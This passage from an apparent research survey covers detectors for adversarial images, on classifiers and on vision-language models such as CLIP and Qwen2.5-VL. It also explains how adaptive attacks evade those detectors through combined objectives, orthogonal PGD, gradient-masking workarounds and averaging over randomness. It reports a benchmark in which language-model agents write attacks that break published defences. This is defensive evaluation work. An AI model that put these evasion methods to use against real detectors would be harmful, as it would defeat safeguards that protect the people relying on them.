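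Results differ on whether adversarial examples have higher or lower energy than clean images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) places them in high-energy regions, where an energy detector would find them, but reports that adversarial training makes their energies almost indistinguishable from those of clean images. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that PGD usually raised the average logit on ImageNet, which tends to lower the energy and make an attack look more normal. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a related score that estimates how probable the input is detected L2 attacks with some reliability. Under L∞, larger PGD budgets made the adversarial examples look more probable, until they were almost undetectable.

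This is probably because attacks stop at different points. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves two classes nearly tied, with no large logit. An attack that continues can raise the winning logit well beyond its usual range. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that the logits keep growing after the confidence has reached 1, and proposes rejecting inputs whose logits are too large. It sets the limit using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. A defender could add a lower limit, but an attacker who stops at an ordinary logit would pass both. Vashagh and Razavi-Far still recommend confidence and energy as baselines because they need no extra network, but warn that they may miss inputs the model misclassifies with high confidence.

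### A second network

A defender can also train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner re-tested three such detectors. Grosse and colleagues had retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network on the pixels of clean and adversarial images, and Metzen and colleagues had trained one on activations from the classifier's hidden layers. A separate detection network outputs one logit, and a value above zero means the estimated probability of an attack is above 50%. The defender can move this threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

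On MNIST, after training on C&W examples, the Grosse and Gong detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of new ones. On CIFAR-10, they had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Metzen's detector, also tested on CIFAR-10, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against C&W, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1 in 350 of this detector's alarms would be correct. All these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the detectors, and Carlini and Wagner later defeated each detector with an attack designed for it.

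### Principal components and reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions, called components, by how much a set of images varies along them. The first few components describe large differences, such as overall brightness, while the last ones describe combinations of pixels that hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples had unusually large values on the last components, so their detector rejects an image if those values are too large.

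Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to how the dataset was made. Each digit is centered in a larger black square, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation. A typical attack changes the border slightly, and the detector responds to this change. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference. The detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, and an attacker could evade detection by leaving the border unchanged.

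Li and Li applied PCA to activations and passed the results through a series of simple classifiers, one per layer. The system accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of the examples from an early attack with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with their C&W attack, the first classifier caught 56% of the adversarial examples and rejected 40% of clean images. False alarms accumulate through the series, and the whole system rejected 98% of clean images.

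A similar method uses reconstruction error as the suspicion score. The defender compresses an input $x$, rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$, and measures $\|x - \hat{x}\|$. To compress the input, the defender can keep only its first few principal components or use an autoencoder, a network that learns the compression from clean data. Clean inputs should have lower error than unusual ones, and the defender can set the threshold using clean inputs alone.

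Reconstruction error has given mixed results on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, compressed the image representations of one such model, CLIP, to ten principal components and found larger reconstruction errors for adversarial images than for clean ones. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports a negligible difference between the two when a trained autoencoder rebuilt the activations of another model. An autoencoder that can rebuild activations from many kinds of images may also rebuild those from adversarial images well.

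### Distances between activations

Several scores measure how far an input's activations are from those of clean images. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer. Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation (KDE), which measures how crowded the region around $h(x)$ is:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

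Here $t$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label. A training image with identical activations contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ contributes 0.02. The detector rejects inputs whose density is below the threshold. It should catch a dog image that the classifier labels "cat" if the image's activations are unlike those of the training images of cats.

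This worked on MNIST against C&W but failed on CIFAR-10. For 80% of the CIFAR-10 images that Carlini and Wagner tried, the adversarial example had a higher density than the clean image it came from. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would therefore score most of these adversarial examples as less suspicious than the originals.

Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how activations normally vary together. The distance from $x$ to class $c$ is

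$$M_c(x) = \sqrt{(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation vector for that class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair moves together. The suspicion score is the distance to the nearest class. The classes share one covariance matrix because there are so many numbers to estimate. For a layer with 512 activations, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

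Suppose a layer has just two activations, which average 4 and 2 for cats. Each has a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Image A has activations of 5 and 3, so both are 1 above average. Its squared distance is $(1 + 1 - 1.6)/0.36 = 1.11$, and its distance is 1.05. Image B has activations of 5 and 1, so one is 1 above average and the other is 1 below. Its squared distance is $(1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10$, and its distance is 3.16. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average, 1.41, but B is much more unusual because its activations differ from the average in opposite directions. If clean cats follow a normal distribution, 5% of them have a distance above 2.45. With a threshold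 of 2.45, the detector accepts A and rejects B, assuming no other class is closer.

A simpler method, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), uses the average distance from $h(x)$ to the $k$ closest clean examples. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the same distances but measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the radius increases. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of points within it, while on a flat surface it quadruples the number, so the growth rate acts as a count of dimensions. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $r_{\max}$ is the largest, the estimate is

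$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_{\max}/r_1) + \dots + \ln(r_{\max}/r_k)}$$

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because almost all of them appear at once as the radius approaches 4. One would expect this pattern for a point some way outside a cluster, and LID detectors assume that adversarial examples are such points. The detectors usually compute the LID at several layers and train a simple classifier on the results, which requires both adversarial and clean examples.

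All of these scores assume that a fooled classifier has unusual activations. Sabour and colleagues made images that are difficult cases for these scores, because the images produced activations that closely matched those of an ordinary photograph.

### Testing a whole set of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether a set of new images could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. If it raises an alarm, something about the new set is different, but the test can't judge any single input because it doesn't identify which images are responsible. It can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a camera switching to night mode.

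The best-known test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $\kappa$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ are clean images and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(x, x') + \kappa(y, y') - 2\kappa(x, y)\big]$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is positive if images are more similar within each set, on average, than between the sets. The defender then pools the two sets, shuffles them into new sets of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. The defender repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. If the new images are clean, shuffling makes no systematic difference, so the test raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time.

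Grosse and colleagues proposed this test for a set that is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial, which should be an easy case. Carlini and Wagner found that it missed C&W attacks with sets of 100 images. On CIFAR-10, it still missed them with all 10,000 test images. They argued that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples. The test's failure isn't surprising if the kernel compares pixels, because the C&W attack needed an average L2 change of only 0.17 on CIFAR-10. That is about a tenth of the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, and far smaller than the difference between two photographs.

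Later tests have done much better by comparing the classifier's activations. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD is still a poor choice because it mainly detects a shift in the average, whereas an attack may change how spread out the activations are. Their first statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets. With their kernel, a set's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. A second statistic compares how the activations vary when small random noise is added to each image. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for how they vary together on clean data, and uses shuffling to set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

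Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against FGSM, PGD, C&W and two other attacks. It detected essentially every set of 50 adversarial examples at budgets of 4/255 or more. They also designed an adaptive version of PGD to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's score low. The table shows how often each test detected a set of adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255. The MMD column gives results for an earlier test on activations.

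| Images in the set | MMD, ordinary PGD | USAD, ordinary PGD | USAD, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2% | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |

The combination matters because detection with 10 images fell from 100% to 18.6% when the adaptive attack targeted the spread statistic on its own. The combination's results are good for an adaptive test, although they come from one type of attack and from sets with no clean images.

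USAD is less reliable when a set mixes clean and adversarial images. In sets of 50, it detected ordinary PGD 90.0% of the time when 20 images were adversarial and 35.0% of the time when 10 were. The spread statistic alone detected 77.8% of the sets with 10, so combining the statistics can also lower the detection rate. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, most sets of 50 would contain no adversarial images, and nearly all the rest would contain just one, which the test would be unlikely to detect. A 5% false-alarm rate would also mean about one false alarm per 1,000 clean images, each flagging a set of 50. USAD therefore suits a defender who expects attacks to arrive in bursts and has another way to identify the adversarial images.

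### Detectors for vision-language models

CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together if the caption fits the image. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues applied k-NN, LID, KDE and Mahalanobis distance to embeddings from two versions of CLIP and two other vision-language models, ALBEF and TCL. Their Mahalanobis score uses a single average for all the clean data instead of one per class.

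GeoDetect's tests covered five classification datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two datasets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. The main attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and disturbed the embedding of the image alone, the embedding that combines image and text, or the image and one word of its caption. For each test, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial inputs and used 80% of them to set the threshold or train the LID classifier, so the detector was fitted to examples of the same attack it was tested on.

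On CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone, k-NN had an AUC of at least 99.6% on all five classification datasets. A threshold that caught 95% of the attacks rejected at most 1.6% of clean images. The results were much worse for attacks on ALBEF's combined embedding. On ImageNet, k-NN had an AUC of 51.9% and had to reject 93.6% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks. Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AUC of 81.4%, but still had to reject 64.8% of clean images.

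Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that adversarial embeddings are, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than clean ones are. They assume the attacker pushes the embedding as far from the clean distribution as possible, so the proof doesn't apply to an attacker who wants the embedding to look ordinary.

In the adaptive test, the attacker tries to keep the detector's score low but has to estimate that score with a different set of clean reference images. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k for the attack that changes only the image.

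| Model | k-NN, fixed attack | k-NN, adaptive attack | LID, fixed attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

On COCO, LID's AUCs were between 83.8% and 94.7% over all the adaptive attacks, much higher than k-NN's, which were between 67.7% and 74.5%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but that is hard to accept for k-NN on Flickr30k, where two of the four results in the table are close to chance.

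Even the better LID results may be too optimistic. For attacks on ALBEF's combined embedding on Flickr30k, LID's AUC rose from 74.3% against the fixed attack to 89.8% against the adaptive one. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the fixed attack, so the best adaptive attack should be at least as hard to detect. The tests used different numbers of reference images, which may explain part of the rise, but the adaptive attack was probably also weaker than it could have been.

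SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, works on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The collection has 32,768 features, and up to 64 can be active for each part of the image. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 500,000 samples, then compared 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones to find the 256 features that responded most strongly to attacks. The suspicion score is the number of these features that are active, averaged over the parts of the image. The best version averages the scores from three layers.

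SAEgis sets its threshold using 100 clean images and a target false-positive rate of 2%, so the threshold depends on those images' two or three highest scores. The test sets were also small, with 100 clean and 100 adversarial images from each of three datasets, one of them medical. All three attacks tested were transfer attacks made on other models. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, SAEgis caught 97.0% of the attacks on average, and 97.7% of the images it rejected were adversarial. A simpler detector that compared ordinary activations did slightly better overall.

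When the dataset changed, on average 93.1% of the images SAEgis rejected were adversarial, compared with 71.4% for the simpler detector. But SAEgis did not always meet the false-positive target. With features and a threshold from medical images, it caught every example of one attack on ordinary photographs but also rejected about 22 of the 100 clean ones. The clean photographs activated more of the selected features than clean medical images did.

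Changing the attack mattered less, as long as the detector used several layers. In one test, the researchers chose features using an older attack and tested them on a newer one. A single deep layer caught 35% of the adversarial images, an early layer caught 91%, and the three-layer version caught 99%. None of the three attacks was designed to evade the detector, so these results don't cover an attacker who tries to keep the 256 features inactive.

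### Moving a detector to a new network

Detectors that use a classifier's activations may stop working when the defender replaces the classifier, because the activations change. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer a detector to the new classifier instead of training a new one from scratch.

One detector takes activations from four layers and condenses each layer's activations into a vector of 128 numbers. It measures how similar the four vectors are and uses the similarities to set how much information passes between them. A small network then turns the result into a probability that the input is adversarial. Training uses clean images and PGD examples with a budget of 8/255.

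Vashagh and Razavi-Far move the detector to a new classifier by keeping the part that compares layers and retraining only the part that condenses the activations. They also run each image through the old classifier and use its activations to make small, limited corrections to the new classifier's activations. The defender therefore has to keep running the old classifier, which adds computation to every query.

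The tests of GraphRectify covered three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of object photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). They used four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, all at 8/255. The attacks on GraphRectify reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 9.0%. Reusing the old detector without retraining gave an AUC of 29.9%, much worse than chance. GraphRectify averaged 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 78.9% against 76.4% for GraphRectify.

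Under adaptive attack, the detector had an AUC of 87.7%, but its accuracy at the standard threshold of 50% was only 70.8%, compared with 66.5% when starting from scratch. With 70.8% accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 58%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give the two rates separately, so readers can't tell how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%.

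The attacks may also have been weaker than they look. GraphRectify did worst against FGSM, which takes a single step, with an AUC of 83.6%. It did best, with an AUC of 91.2%, against an attack that took 100 steps towards the same goal, which gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. The longer attack may have used its extra steps to make the classifier's mistakes more confident. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

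## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

A suspicion score is a function of the image, just as the logits are, so an attacker who knows the function can search for an image with a low score in the same way as for one with a wrong label. Many of the detection results above come from tests against attackers who did not try to lower the score. In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks directly at confidence, energy, Mahalanobis and activation scores and achieved bypass rates between 97% and 100%.

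### Adding a second goal

Let $S(x)$ be the suspicion score and $\tau$ the threshold. Starting from a clean image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker now needs an image $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad C(x') \ne y, \qquad S(x') \le \tau$$

A fixed attack tries to meet only the first two conditions. If a detector catches 99% of its examples, we learn that images meeting those two conditions usually fail the third when the attacker isn't trying to meet it. An adaptive attacker needs only one exception for each clean image. At a budget of 8/255, most values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 levels, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ images to choose from, or about $10^{3780}$. Testing a few thousand of them, all found by a search that ignored the detector, can't rule out exceptions. The count doesn't prove that exceptions exist, though, and a good enough detector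 would leave none.

An adaptive attacker can choose the distribution $Q$ in the total variation limit given earlier, and has a strong incentive to choose one that overlaps with the distribution of clean inputs.

Trying candidates at random would take far too long. Most attacks instead use the gradient, a list of slopes, one per pixel value, that gives how fast some quantity rises or falls as that value changes. This kind of search needs a single quantity to reduce, so the usual approach is to add the two goals together:

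$$\min_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \; L(x') + \lambda\, S(x')$$

Here $L$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the detector's score gets.

The weighted sum can miss a suitable image even when one exists. This invented example has three candidates. A negative $L$ means the classifier mislabels the image, and a negative $S$ means the detector accepts it.

| Image | $L$ | $S$ | Outcome | Total with $\lambda = 1$ |
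|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 2 | wrong label, rejected | −8 |
| B | 2 | −10 | right label, accepted | −8 |
| C | −1 | −1 | wrong label, accepted | −2 |

Only C is a successful attack. C has the lowest total only if $\lambda$ is both above 3, to beat A, and below 1/3, to beat B, so no weight works. A researcher who ran this attack might conclude that the detector was robust, when the attack had used its whole budget on a goal it had already met.

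Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem perturbation waste. Their attack avoids it by working only on whichever goal the image does not yet meet. Against four published detectors that nobody had previously broken, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 50% in every case.

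One of the four was the honeypot defence, which trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns. Attacks are expected to rediscover these patterns, and the detector looks for the activations they cause. It detects FGSM with an AUC of 99.4%. The defence's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same budget and a false-positive rate of 5%, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time. Even when the detector was allowed to reject half of all clean images, their attack succeeded 93% of the time. A slightly different version of the attack, with the same two goals, succeeded only 50.5% of the time at that setting, so a detector's measured strength can depend heavily on details of the attack's search.

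### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner's founding study of adaptive attacks on detectors covered ten schemes from seven papers. They found six of the ten much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Metzen's network and the density score, whose results against fixed attacks appear earlier, were two of these.

Carlini and Wagner designed a separate objective for the fully informed attacker to use against each detector. When the detector was a separate network, for example, they treated it and the classifier as one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", and looked for the nearest image that this combined classifier assigned to a wrong class other than "adversarial". They could defeat all ten schemes, so they compared them by how much more they had to change the image. The table gives the average L2 change.

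| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on pixels (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on hidden activations (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

To evade the first two detectors, the attacker had to change images 10% to 13% more on MNIST and less than 5% more on CIFAR-10. Metzen's detector increased the required change by 34%, but the change was so small to begin with that the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Density estimation did best of the four, but only on MNIST, where evading it took an L2 change of 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit.

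Carlini and Wagner defeated the detector that depended on MNIST's black border by restricting their changes to the leading principal components. The detector uses the last components, so it missed these changes. Another scheme blurs each image before classifying it, which removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence C&W examples. But a blur is mathematically one more layer at the front of the network, and fooling the network with that layer included took no larger change than fooling the original.

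A third scheme shows how the choice of comparison can make a defence look stronger than it is. The scheme gives a simple classifier only the first few principal components of each digit. With 25 components, the classifier was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same design with all 784. However, an undefended convolutional network (the standard design for images) was more accurate and harder to fool than either.

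Keeping the parameters secret would not have helped much. To imitate an attacker who knows only the type of defence, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one model on each half. They created adversarial examples against the first model and tested them on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against Grosse's defence, the same as against an undefended classifier, and the average change to the input rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. For the density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one who had the detector.

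Five of the ten schemes added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also warned that testing a detector with the most obvious attack objective often made it look much stronger than it was. Later studies found the same problem in many published tests.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues looked for it in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

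One of the seven replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the markings on a thermometer. Values of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, and the row doesn't change until the value passes 0.7, when one digit flips. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to move the pixel. The defence's developers measured an accuracy of 50% under their own attack at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues estimated the slopes from a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

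The developers had also combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. But the network had learned to resist a weak attack. Against the stronger one, its accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 50% or so that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Steps and breaks like these are one form of gradient masking. Very long computations are another, because slopes can shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large as they pass through many stages. Randomness also masks gradients, because when a defence changes something at random on each run, the slope measured in one run may be a poor guide to the slope in the next.

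An attacker can deal with randomness by averaging. Let $f_r(x)$ be the output when the random choice is $r$. The slope of the average output equals the average of the slopes, and a sample of $n$ runs approximates it:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_{r_i}(x)$$

The attacker doesn't need to predict the defender's random choices, only to know the distribution they come from, because averaging measurements over many draws from it reduces the noise. Suppose the true slope is 1 and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement has the wrong sign 37% of the time, the average of 10 has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and the average of 100 less than 0.1% of the time. An adversarial example found by this averaging works for most random choices, including ones the attacker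 never tried.

One defence randomly resizes each ImageNet picture and pads it with a random border. Its developers' strongest attack left it with an accuracy of 32.8%. They had considered attacking over a much larger range of random choices but dismissed this as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over samples from the whole range and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

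Athalye and colleagues found that the LID detector, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input, missed high-confidence adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. The detector's developers had tried an adaptive attack, which didn't work, and took this as evidence that the detector was hard to evade.

These attacks don't break every defense. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031. Its developers had already checked for the usual signs of gradient masking.

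Transfer attacks can get around gradient masking. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine recent defences against attackers who could submit images and see the labels. The attackers used those labels to train a substitute model, then made adversarial examples for the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

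### Thirteen defences tested by their developers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences to see whether the better testing had produced better defences.

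The researchers circumvented all thirteen defences, although the developers of almost all of them had included an adaptive test. Most of the defended classifiers did no better than an undefended one. The thirteen included ensembles and detectors that add random noise. The researchers sent their results to the developers of each defence, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how their own defence differed. Others had attacked every component of a complicated system when only one or two mattered. Tramèr and colleagues also found attack objectives that would have failed even with a perfect search, because their lowest value didn't correspond to a successful attack. The weighted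 sum in the invented case has this flaw, since with $\lambda = 1$ its lowest totals belong to images A and B, neither of which is a successful attack.

For many detectors, the best objective was one that Sabour and colleagues had introduced in 2016, which alters an image so that its activations nearly match those of an ordinary image from another class. A detector that accepts the ordinary image will probably accept the altered one too, and the classifier will probably give both the same label. Because one objective serves both goals, the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight to balance them.

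Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that a successful attack on one version of a defence shows the underlying idea is worthless, and they accept that some of these techniques might help in another form. Still, if almost all of a group of defences passed their developers' adaptive tests and all of them then failed somebody else's, a developer's report of having tested an adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

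### Can attacks be automated?

The "key message" of the 2020 study was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Two of its authors, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can devise and run such attacks. It gives a language model the code of a defence, a budget and 1,000 images to alter, and lets the model write and run programs. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

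The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences in real, messy research code, and 24 versions rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The first results appeared in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) updated them in July with a newer model and a combined score for the agents.

| Agent | Course versions broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
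| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Many of the failures were ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 published defences running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. None of the models in the first round broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

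An attack only has to halve the accuracy to succeed on the benchmark, so a success is weaker than a full break. Some of the defences had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. The researchers doubt this mattered much, because giving the model the attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

Taken literally, the 2020 claim is now wrong, since agents broke more than a third of the published defences without a person designing each attack. Its narrower point, that every defence needs its own attack, still holds, because the agents wrote one for each. Coding agents have improved greatly since mid-2025, so these scores are best treated as a lower bound on what agents can now do. Lack of expertise no longer justifies publishing a detector without an adaptive test, and defenders shouldn't assume that attackers will lack that expertise either.

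### What a failed attack leaves open

When an attack fails, the budget may contain no adversarial example that the detector accepts, or the search may have missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a bad proof without disproving the theorem, and should likewise assume that a defence isn't robust until its evaluation gives good reason to think otherwise.

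Zimmermann and colleagues propose testing the attack on a network that is sure to have adversarial examples. They take one clean image and generate random altered copies of it, some well inside the budget and others at its edge. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer with one that separates the two groups perfectly. Every copy at the edge is then an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the clean image. If the original attack can't find any adversarial example in this network, its failure against the real one is very weak evidence that the defense works. They also try random guessing to check that the test isn't too easy.

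Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the researchers broke the other two.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are ones that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version by luck, because a detector built for the original task may reject very little in the new one. The second version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and reverses the attacker's goal, so the attack has to find an input that is rejected. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of the two. Passing both is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the attack is strong enough for the real system.

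*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) extends the idea by planting known weaknesses, called canaries, in the network during training. It reports systematic weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed in several defences, including some certified defences.

Athalye and colleagues list five cheaper checks. There is probably something wrong with an attack if:

- a single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps
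- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the attack misses
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more successes
- the attack still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited

The last check works because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one of something else. The tests of GraphRectify and GeoDetect, described earlier, both produced warning signs of this kind. These signs suggest that the tests were too weak to show that either detector is strong, though they don't prove that either one is weak.

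### Counting successes and false alarms

An adaptive attack has to be designed after the defence is complete. If the developers change the detector in response, they need a new attack designed for the new version. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every available attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can use both. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing time, since a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

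Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a recent defence on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. AutoAttack, a standard suite that needs no tuning, succeeded 52% of the time, while the corrected version of an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. The defence's developer had found an error in the first version, which ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. With a budget of 8/255, two stages could therefore change a pixel value by 16/255. For the corrected attack, the researchers saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the originals.

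A high detection rate can also depend on careful tuning and come with many false alarms. AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, strengthens the activations linked to features a person would recognise, such as the eyes and nose, and weakens the others. It rejects an image if this changes the label. Its developers reported that it caught 97% of the examples from one attack that places a patch on the face. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports that it caught 19% with the same code and data.

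The difference came from a single setting, which controls how much the detector strengthens those activations. The default was 60, and changing it to 8 reproduced the reported 97% exactly. Reproducing the results reported for other attacks required settings of 12, 14, 16.5 and 19. A defender can't know which attack is coming, so can't choose the setting to suit it. Ma and Ye also report that the results changed with the operating system and software framework, but each of those comparisons covered at most four attacks.

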